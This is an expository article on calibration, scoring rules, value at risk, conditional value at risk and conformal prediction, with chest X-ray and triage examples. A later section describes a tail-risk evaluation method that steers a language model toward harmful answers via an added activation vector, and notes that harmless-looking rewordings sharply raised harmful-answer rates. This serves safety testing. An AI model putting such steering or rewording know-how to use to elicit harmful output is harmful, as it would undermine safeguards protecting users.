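# Risk-averse prediction and uncertainty quantification in high-stakes decisions

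## Predictions, utilities and calibrated probabilities

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how wrong a prediction might be. It usually produces a number or a set to accompany the prediction, such as a 90% probability of rain or a short list of possible diagnoses. People want these mainly because they have to act before anyone knows the truth. Decision theory, the other half of the subject, studies which action to take given the probabilities and how good or bad each outcome would be.

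The standard, risk-neutral rule for making decisions is to take the action with the best average result. A risk-averse decision maker gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in the average. The difference matters in medicine, driving and finance, where a model can be right on average but occasionally cause severe harm.

### From a prediction to an action

A model that reads a chest X-ray and returns "90% normal" has made a prediction. Sending the patient home is an action, and whether it is the right one also depends on what would happen to the patient if the X-ray were abnormal.

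Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) add a table of utilities in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. A utility is a number for how good an action is, given the true state. Their task has four possible conditions and four actions, and each pair of condition and action has a utility from 0 to 10.

| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
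| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Further testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Kiyani and colleagues drafted these numbers with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, and they are not suitable as clinical guidance. Testing a healthy person loses 6 points compared with leaving them alone, and failing to test someone with pneumonia loses 7. Few doctors would rate those two errors so similarly, and much of what follows depends on that similarity.

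Now take a patient for whom the probabilities are 0.90 normal, 0.04 pneumonia, 0.05 COVID-19 and 0.01 lung opacity. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, with each condition weighted by its probability:

- No action: 0.90 × 10 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.01
- Further testing: 0.90 × 4 + 0.04 × 7 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.38
- Quarantine: 0.90 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.46
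- Antibiotics: 0.90 × 2 + 0.04 × 10 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.39

A risk-neutral agent chooses to do nothing, by a wide margin. If the relative probabilities of the three illnesses stay the same, doing nothing remains its best choice until the total probability of illness passes about 44%. A risk-averse agent could well choose differently, because it would rank the four actions by something other than average utility, such as value at risk (the utility an action reaches with a chosen high probability) or conditional value at risk (the average utility over the worst cases).

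In machine learning, "risk" means average loss rather than danger, so a model with low risk can still be dangerous. Loss falls as utility rises. If the loss is 10 minus the utility, doing nothing for this patient has a risk of 0.99, the lowest of the four actions, even though it leaves every sick patient with a utility of 0 or 1.

### Calibration, and what it guarantees

The calculations above assumed that the probabilities were correct. A model's probabilities are usually somewhat wrong, but we can only check them over many cases, because a single patient either has COVID-19 or doesn't. A forecaster is calibrated if, among cases given a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. With four conditions, the requirement is stronger. Among all patients who receive the forecast (0.90, 0.04, 0.05, 0.01), 90% must be normal, 4% must have pneumonia and so on, and the same must hold for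 every other forecast the model makes.

For a risk-neutral agent this is enough, in a precise sense. No rule that uses only the forecasts has a higher average utility than acting as if calibrated forecasts were true. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proved a general version, and Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof. Picture 1,000 patients who all received the example forecast. Calibration means that 900 of them are normal, 40 have pneumonia, 50 have COVID-19 and 10 have lung opacity. A rule that looks only at the forecast can't tell these people apart, so it must treat them alike. (It could toss coins, but a mixture of actions never beats the best one.) Whichever action the rule picks, the average over the 1,000 is exactly the figure already computed: 9.01 for no action, 4.38 for testing. So the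 action that looks best on paper is the best for the group, and the same holds for the group behind every other forecast. In symbols, with q for the forecast, s for the true state and a(q) for any rule:

E[u(a(q), s)] = E[Σₛ q(s) u(a(q), s)] ≤ E[maxₐ Σₛ q(s) u(a, s)]

The equality relies on calibration. It is also useful in itself, because it tells the hospital in advance that this group's loss will average 9.01. Zhao and colleagues call this accurate loss estimation, and it is useful when outcomes arrive months later or never.

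All of this concerns averages, but 90 of the 1,000 patients sent home have pneumonia or COVID-19 and end with a utility of 0. In an experiment by Kiyani and colleagues on a public collection of chest X-rays, a recalibrated model combined with the risk-neutral rule earned the highest average utility of any method compared, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19.

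The guarantee also covers only rules that use the same forecasts. Suppose the example probabilities are the overall rates in a clinic, and a forecaster gives them to every patient without looking at any films. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but acting on the forecasts sends everybody home and earns 9.01 points per patient, while someone who could name each condition with certainty would earn 10. Calibration therefore does not ensure accuracy. However, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) restates the older result that an agent acting on calibrated forecasts never does worse overall than one who knows only the base rate.

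A second forecaster can also break the limit. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) considers someone who should prepare for rain exactly when its probability exceeds one half. Suppose, for example, that it rains on 20% of days and that two calibrated forecasters, whose evidence is independent given the weather, both announce 40%. Someone who sees only one forecast should not prepare, but the two together imply a 64% chance of rain, so someone who sees both should.

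Full calibration can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of classes, so Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration, which requires only that predicted and actual average losses agree for the decision makers in question. When those decision makers choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed becomes manageable. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that acting on the forecast remains the best worst-case rule under this weaker condition.

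Most published evaluations check an even weaker property, using the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top answer, then averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Simeone points out that its value depends on the arbitrary choice of bins. A more serious problem is that it only assesses the calibration of the top answer. Zhao and colleagues showed that this kind of calibration is exactly what one needs to choose between naming an answer and saying "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. It isn't enough for choosing among four treatments with sixteen different utilities, so a low ECE gives little reason to trust the X-ray calculations above.

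### Scoring rules

Proper scoring rules can separate the clinic's lazy forecaster from a good one, which calibration alone can't do. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating their real belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises that to 0.25, and reporting certainty to 0.30.

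The logarithmic score is minus the log of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. For a forecast of 0.99 when the event does not happen, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely scores just as well by announcing 99%.

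*Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a result known since Savage's work in 1971: a penalty is a proper scoring rule exactly when some decision problem generates it. The X-ray table, for example, generates a penalty of 10 minus the utility of the action that the forecast leads to. Under this rule, "90% normal" and "60% normal" receive the same penalty because both lead to sending the patient home, whereas the Brier score penalizes them differently. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a hospital that picks a model by its Brier score may be picking it for a decision the hospital doesn't face.

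### Two kinds of uncertainty

A fair coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice). The probabilities are known exactly, but the result is still undetermined. If a coin is bent and nobody has tossed it, the probability of heads is itself unknown. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

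The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a spinning coin could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if two illnesses look identical on X-rays, a swab might distinguish them even though more X-rays would not.

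Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1 and can't tell which. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it means the number of candidates left. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that the usual estimators often measure much the same thing.

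More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is informative about the case being predicted, a condition that the common account leaves out. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example. All the training cases come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the case to predict lies in another region, where a hidden switch fixes the label. A million more cases from the first region leave the forecast at 50%, but a single observation from the second is enough to determine the label.

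The split does not affect the choice of a risk-neutral agent who acts once and accepts the averaged probabilities. It matters when an agent is deciding whether to gather more evidence, or is unwilling to risk much on probabilities that might be wrong.

### Where the estimates come from

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the model's own output. An image classifier outputs numbers that sum to one, and engineers often adjust them by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. Engineers can also train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that this disagreement can fall to zero while the real uncertainty remains unchanged, because the disagreement partly reflects how the networks were trained. Bayesian methods keep a distribution over the model's parameters and average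 the predictions across it, though the exact calculation is infeasible for large models, so practitioners use approximations.

Commercial providers of language models often withhold the underlying probabilities, so researchers either sample many answers and measure how much they vary or prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Stated confidence has mostly been too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right about 82% of the time with a stated confidence of about 98%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the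 evidence was easy to find.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score on 15 models and 200 four-choice questions. Guessing at random and admitting it, with a stated 25%, earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The same team reports that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models concerned tie at 0.103, so that particular contrast is thin.

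### When the cases change

Calibration depends on both the forecaster and the population. Under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those used for training and testing, the calibration guarantee can fail even if the model is unchanged.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied X-rays from three institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% and 1.0% of those from the other two. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one of the others and measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sites and 0.815 at the third. Ranking patients only by which of the two hospitals they came from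 gave an AUC of 0.861, so part of the network's 0.931 had little to do with the patients' lungs. Across their tests, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

The problem persists in more recent work. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard image networks on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest films, and tested them on films from another hospital system. AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 points across two conditions, although the Stanford test set held only 202 films and the error bars overlap for one of the four comparisons. They then applied temperature scaling fitted on the Stanford films. Because the networks had been slightly underconfident on those films, the correction raised their confidence in every prediction at the new hospital. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four comparisons.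 For one network detecting fluid around the lungs, it rose from 0.721 to 0.764 while the calibration error (ECE) stayed at 0.181, so monitoring ECE alone would have missed the change.

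## Risk aversion: how it is measured and why models are tested for it

For the example patient, doing nothing has the best average utility but also a 9% chance of a utility of 0. A risk-averse agent usually uses value at risk, conditional value at risk or the worst case instead of the average.

### Value at risk, conditional value at risk and the worst case

The value at risk (VaR) of an action a at level α is the utility that the action reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α:

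VaR_α(a) = the largest ν for which P(u(a, s) ≥ ν) ≥ 1 − α

Doing nothing yields 10 with probability 90% and at least 1 with probability 91%. Both probabilities are below 95%, so its VaR at α = 5% is 0. Further testing never yields less than 4, so its VaR is 4. An agent that maximizes VaR at this level therefore orders the test.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average utility over the worst fraction α of cases. It is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or the superquantile. If nothing is done, the worst 5% of cases all have utility 0, so the CVaR at the 5% level is 0. The worst 12% consist of 9 percentage points with utility 0, 1 point with utility 1 and 2 points with utility 10, so the CVaR at the 12% level is (0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.12 = 1.75.

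The worst case is simply the lowest utility among all conditions that have any probability at all, however small.

| Action | Average | VaR, 5% | VaR, 12% | CVaR, 5% | CVaR, 12% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 9.01 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Further testing | 4.38 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2.46 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Antibiotics | 2.39 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

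At the 12% level, maximizing VaR and maximizing CVaR lead to different decisions. The VaR of doing nothing rises to 10, because a 90% chance of a good result is now enough, so an agent that maximizes VaR sends the patient home. An agent that maximizes CVaR still orders the test, which has a CVaR of 4, against 1.75 for doing nothing. The decisions differ because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If leaving pneumonia or COVID-19 untreated had a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, the VaR of doing nothing at 12% would still be 10, while its CVaR would fall to about −748.

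VaR also changes abruptly. By VaR, the test is better at every level below 10%, and doing nothing is better from 10% upward. The CVaR of doing nothing rises gradually and overtakes that of the test only when α passes 16.5%. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero, so changing α alone can move the agent from risk neutrality to extreme caution.

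Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding the worst cases first. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that avoids this step. Written for utilities, it is:

CVaR_α(a) = max over v of { v − E[max(v − u(a, s), 0)] / α }

Here v is a trial cutoff, and the second term is a penalty for the average shortfall below it. For doing nothing at the 12% level, a cutoff of 4 gives 4 − (0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 3) / 0.12 = 0.75. A cutoff of 10 gives 10 − (0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 9) / 0.12 = 1.75, which is the maximum and therefore the CVaR. The cutoff that gives this maximum is the VaR. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that this formula makes CVaR usable in machine learning. With the cutoff fixed, the objective is an average over separate cases, and engineers know how to train networks on averages.

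CVaR is also the average utility after an opponent multiplies the probabilities of bad outcomes by up to 1/α and takes the difference from the good ones. At α = 12% the factor is 8.33, so the 9% chance of a utility of 0 becomes 75%, the 1% chance of a utility of 1 becomes 8.3%, and only 16.7% remains for the healthy outcome. The average is again 1.75. The agent still believes the original probabilities but weights them pessimistically, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent distrusts the probabilities themselves.

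A hospital's measured risk depends on whether it computes CVaR for each patient and averages the results, or computes CVaR once for all patients pooled together. Suppose half the patients have a 10% chance of losing 10 points and the other half never lose anything. Averaging each patient's CVaR of the loss at 5% gives 5, because the safe patients offset the others. Pooling all patients and averaging the worst 5% of losses gives 10. Löhr and colleagues choose the pooled version for this reason.

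### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and three co-authors listed conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and they called a measure coherent if it meets them all. For losses, the conditions are:

- An investment that loses at least as much as another in every situation has at least as much risk.
- Adding a certain loss raises the risk by exactly that loss.
- Doubling the investment doubles the risk.
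- Two investments together have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR is coherent, but VaR can violate the last condition. Suppose a bank has two $100 loans, and each independently has a 4% chance of defaulting and losing the full amount. At the 5% level, each loan alone has a VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 96%. The chance of no loss on both loans is 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 92.2%, which is less than 95%. Their combined VaR is therefore $100, more than the sum of their separate VaRs.

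A bank that manages its VaR would therefore rather lend $200 to one borrower (VaR zero) than $100 to each of two. Judged by CVaR, the two smaller loans are the better choice. The single large loan has a CVaR of 0.04 × 200 / 0.05 = $160. With two borrowers, both default with probability 0.16%, and the rest of the worst 5% of outcomes are single defaults, so the CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = $103.20.

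VaR remains common. Kiyani et al. and Simeone both take it as the goal of a risk-averse agent. A practical advantage is that VaR estimates don't depend on the few most extreme losses in the data.

### Risk aversion and unequal costs

An agent can order the test without being risk-averse. Suppose missing a case of COVID-19 has a utility of −200 instead of 0. The expected utility of doing nothing is then 0.90 × 10 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.05 × (−200) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.99, while that of testing is still 4.38, so a risk-neutral agent orders the test too. It does so whenever the utility of a missed case is below about −93.

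A model that orders a test may be risk-averse, or it may be risk-neutral with a utility table that heavily penalizes missing COVID-19. A second patient can distinguish the two. Suppose the probabilities are 94% normal, 4% pneumonia, 1% COVID-19 and 1% lung opacity. The risk-neutral agent, whose table assigns −200 to missing COVID-19, sends this patient home (expected utility 7.41 against 4.22). An agent that uses the original table and maximizes CVaR at 5% still orders the test (CVaR 4 against 0). A fair test of risk aversion therefore has to state the utilities and include cases in which the best action on average differs from the best action in the tail.

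### Why a model trained on CVaR misreports its probabilities

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities because the forecaster minimizes the average penalty. Löhr and colleagues show that the rules no longer do this when the forecaster minimizes the CVaR of the penalties instead.

The example uses the logarithmic score, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two outcomes. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula counts only the part of a penalty above a cutoff, which the example fixes at 0.5. A forecaster who honestly reports 80% for the likely outcome gets a penalty of 0.22 if it occurs, which is below the cutoff and doesn't count. If the unlikely outcome occurs, the penalty is 1.61, which is 1.11 above the cutoff, so the average excess is 0.2 × 1.11 = 0.22. Lowering the report to 61% raises the penalty for the likely outcome to 0.5, which still doesn't count, and reduces the other penalty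 to 0.93, so the average excess falls to 0.09. Below 61%, the penalty for the likely outcome would also exceed the cutoff, and the average excess would rise. The best report is therefore about 0.61 and 0.39, although it raises the ordinary average penalty from 0.50 to 0.59.

Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, an honest report is no longer the best one when it would put the penalties of some outcomes, but not all, above the cutoff. In the example, the best report is 61% for every true probability above 61%, so the reports don't distinguish a 70% case from a 99% case. In actual training, the cutoff is the VaR of the penalties across the population rather than a value set by hand, so the best report for one patient depends on who the other patients are.

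A hospital that checks the calibration of such a model will find it underconfident. A doctor who takes the 39% literally and then applies a cautious rule counts the caution twice. It therefore seems better for the model to output calibrated probabilities and for whoever chooses the action to apply the risk aversion. Testers can then check the probabilities and the risk aversion separately.

### The argument for testing tails

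The case for making risk-averse prediction a central test of models in high-stakes use has four premises:

1. Average scores hide rare, severe harm.
2. In high-stakes use, rare and severe harm is most of what matters.
3. Testers can measure how models behave in their worst cases.
4. Models that look equal on average differ in their worst cases.

If all four hold, a hospital or bank that compares models by their averages can end up with the wrong one.

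### Does severity belong in the utilities?

Löhr and colleagues simulated an emergency department whose patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis. A model can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 points for sending a septic patient home, 8 for admitting a healthy person to intensive care, and between 0 and 2 for the right decision. A standard network combined with the risk-neutral rule had a mean penalty of 1.63 and a CVaR of 10.2. The team's risk-averse method raised the mean to 1.97 but lowered the CVaR to 6.7.

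The team built the simulation to be difficult. The training data included only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in one unusual subgroup. When the team included 30, the standard network's CVaR improved to 7.4, compared with about 6.5 for the risk-averse method.

A defender of expected utility theory would say the cost table is wrong. If sending a septic patient home is so terrible, the table should assign it 200 points, and the average would then reflect the harm. The defender could cite the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average of some utility. Those utilities are derived from the agent's own choices among gambles, so they already include its attitude to risk. On this view, if an agent is risk-averse about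 its utilities, the utilities are wrong.

The most disputed condition is independence, which says that if an agent prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third option should not change that preference. CVaR violates it. Suppose A is a certain utility of 4, and B is a 96% chance of 10 and a 4% chance of 0. At the 5% level, A has a CVaR of 4 and B has a CVaR of 2, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose the agent chooses before a coin toss, and gets 10 on heads whatever it chose and its chosen option on tails. The CVaR with A is still 4, but with B it rises to 6, because the chance of a 0 has fallen to 2%. The agent therefore plans to take B, but if the coin lands tails and it can choose again, it switches to A. Changing plans when nothing surprising has happened looks irrational to many decision theorists.

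The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk aversion in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, as well as how good and how likely each one is. She values a gamble as its worst utility plus the sum of each further improvement in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. With r(p) = p², doing nothing for the example patient is worth 0 + 0.91² × 1 + 0.90² × 9 = 8.12 and testing is worth about 4.03, so this moderate degree of risk aversion doesn't change the decision. CVaR has the same form with a more extreme function, which is zero until p passes 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. Buchak rejects independence as a requirement of rationality, so the coin example would not persuade her, but she has to explain how her agents should make plans.

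Testers don't have to settle this dispute. Expected utility theory justifies averaging the right utilities, but most benchmarks average something else, such as an error rate that counts a missed cancer the same as a missed cold. So even a risk-neutral hospital needs to know what happens in the worst cases if its utilities differ from the benchmark's. This justifies reporting the tail of the results, but it is a much weaker reason to build models that act on CVaR by default.

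### Caution over many patients

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that receives a million queries a day will give one harmful answer a day on average, even if the chance of harm is only one in a million per query. In the simulated emergency department, catastrophic decisions accounted for most of the risk-neutral model's mean cost. This finding supports the case for risk aversion, but it also supports the case for simply minimizing average cost, since lowering an average made up mostly of severe harm already means preventing severe harm.

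The strongest objection is that risk aversion can lower total utility when a decision is repeated many times. If 1,000 patients receive the example forecast and all of them are tested, as CVaR at 5% recommends, the 100 sick patients gain 770 points in total compared with doing nothing. The 900 healthy patients lose 6 points each, or 5,400 in total. Total utility falls from 9,010 to 4,380.

Even a very risk-averse hospital director might object to this policy. If the patients' conditions are independent and the forecasts are right, differences in patients' luck largely average out over 1,000 people. If the hospital does nothing, the average utility per patient is 9.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the worst 5% of such groups average about 8.8, twice what testing achieves. Given the same table, an agent that is risk-averse about the group's total would therefore advise doing nothing,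 while an agent that is risk-averse about each patient would advise testing.

One reply is that adding up points lets many small conveniences outweigh a death, which many people reject. The other is that errors may not be independent, because the same model handles all the patients. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault, such as an unnoticed change of scanner, has made the forecast wrong for the whole group, and that 80% of the patients are then actually ill. Doing nothing would average about 2.1 points in that case, while testing everyone would still average about 4.3 in the worst 5% of groups. Risk aversion about the total now favors the test. The case for caution is therefore strongest where errors are shared, for example under distribution shift.

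The objection also affects test design. In the triage simulation, admitting every patient to intensive care would give a CVaR of 8, lower than the risk-neutral model's 10.2, but a mean cost of 5.8. Two of the cautious methods that Löhr and colleagues compared also lowered the CVaR by admitting nearly everyone, at roughly three times the mean cost of the alternatives. Testers need to report the mean cost alongside the CVaR, because a model could score well on the CVaR alone by being cautious in every case.

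### Few cases in the tail

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the paper combined these ratings into one harm score. It reported each tested model's average score and its CVaR, here the average score over the worst 5% of prompts.

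The CVaR uses only the worst 5% of the 901 prompts, or about 45, so its estimate is less precise than the average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval runs from 2.00 to 2.31 for the average and from 6.89 to 10.17 for the CVaR. Relative to its estimate, the CVaR interval is nearly three times as wide. The rates of rarer harms are even harder to estimate. If a test of n independent cases finds no severe error, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Even with no severe errors on the 202 Stanford chest films mentioned earlier, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

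For language models, Angell and colleagues found a way around part of this problem. Their method is importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version, which produces harmful ones far more often, and a language model judges which answers are harmful.
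3. They multiply each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one, and then average over all the samples.

For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original's rate of 0.01%. With 500 ordinary samples, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates.

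They also used these estimates to predict the risk of untested requests. If 1% of requests have a harm probability above some threshold, 300 randomly chosen requests have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The team estimated harm probabilities for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and its results depend on the judge. It also relies on the randomness in a language model's answers. A typical X-ray classifier always gives the same answer for the same film, so its rare failures come from rare patients, whom a tester can't make more common by changing the model. Even for language models, the probability of failure depends heavily on the input. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised the estimated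 probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

### Do tail measures change the ranking of models?

The tail and the average can rank models differently, so testers comparing models have reason to measure both. Angell and colleagues found a clear reversal when they gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when each model gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama had looked slightly safer with few answers per request, and the order changed after 1,000.

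The evidence from SHARP is much weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar averages, but in the published results, models whose averages are within 10% of each other differ by at most 13% in CVaR. Ranking the 11 models by CVaR instead of the average swaps only one neighboring pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their intervals overlap on both measures.

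| Model | Average harm (95% interval) | CVaR, worst 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387–0.516) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402–0.524) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 (1.105–1.312) | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 (1.185–1.408) | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) |

Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that reverses when tail risk is considered, but the two models rank seventh and eighth on both the average and CVaR. The paper also proposes excluding every model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 4 leaves five models, and a limit of 0.6 on the average leaves the same five.

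In economic forecasting, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats a model's gain in accuracy over a benchmark as an investment return. On quarterly US data, models often ranked differently by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, than by the usual average error. The Survey of Professional Forecasters was not the most accurate, but it was hard to beat because it rarely failed badly.

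In *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026), simple models designed for finance moved up the ranking when the score penalized forecasts that were too low in turbulent markets, and some models with a good average error moved down. However, a risk-neutral bank would also want a score that penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, so this result supports testing with the right utilities more than testing for risk aversion.

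Reversals also occur between ways of using a single model, as in the triage simulation and in the X-ray experiment by Kiyani and colleagues, where the policy with the best average made the most critical mistakes. The premise that models with equal averages have different tails is true in some settings and nearly false in at least one, so a tester has to check it for each task.

### Who chooses the level?

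The advice for the example patient changes at a level of 10% under VaR and 16.5% under CVaR, and the mathematics doesn't determine which level is right. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes one answer, an AI "proxy agent" that represents its user and should adopt the user's attitude to risk. Kiyani and colleagues likewise leave the level to the user. In a hospital, it isn't obvious whether the user is the patient, the doctor or the insurer. They may all want different levels, and the patient bears most of the harm.

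Using the average is also a choice of level, because the average is CVaR at a level of 100%. Testers can report results at many levels and let whoever will use the model choose among them. The exact level may matter little when comparing models. In SHARP, moving from the worst 5% of prompts to the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% reversed the order of only one of the 55 pairs of models.

An evaluation can also state the level and check whether the model follows it. For the example patient, the right answer under CVaR is to order the test at the 5% level and to do nothing at the 20% level, where doing nothing is worth 5.05 and testing is worth 4. A model that orders the test at both levels is cautious, but it isn't using the stated level.

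## Prediction sets and worst-case choice

The VaR figures for the example patient are right only if the model's probabilities are right, and a hospital can't assume they are. A prediction set is a list of possible conditions, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability such as 95%. A simple procedure can build such a set from any model, even a badly calibrated one. An agent that cares about VaR can act on the set alone, and with the right set it loses nothing by ignoring the probabilities.

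### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed around 2000, turns a model's outputs into prediction sets. The most common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model and calibration cases, which are labeled cases not used in training. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and accepts a miss rate of 5%, so that the set may leave out the true condition for one patient in 20.

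1. The hospital picks a score for how poorly a condition fits an X-ray. The simplest is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the condition.
2. It computes the score of the true condition for each of the 99 calibration cases.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, it scores all four conditions and puts in the set every condition whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

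If the cutoff is 0.955, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 4.5%. The example patient's set is then {normal, COVID-19}, because pneumonia has a probability of only 4%.

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the choice of cutoff with an argument about ranks. They add the score of the new patient's true condition to the other 99. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. If it is among them, it can't exceed the cutoff, so the true condition is in the set.

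With n calibration cases and a miss rate of α, the cutoff is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than the number of scores (19 for 18 cases, for example), so the set has to include every condition.

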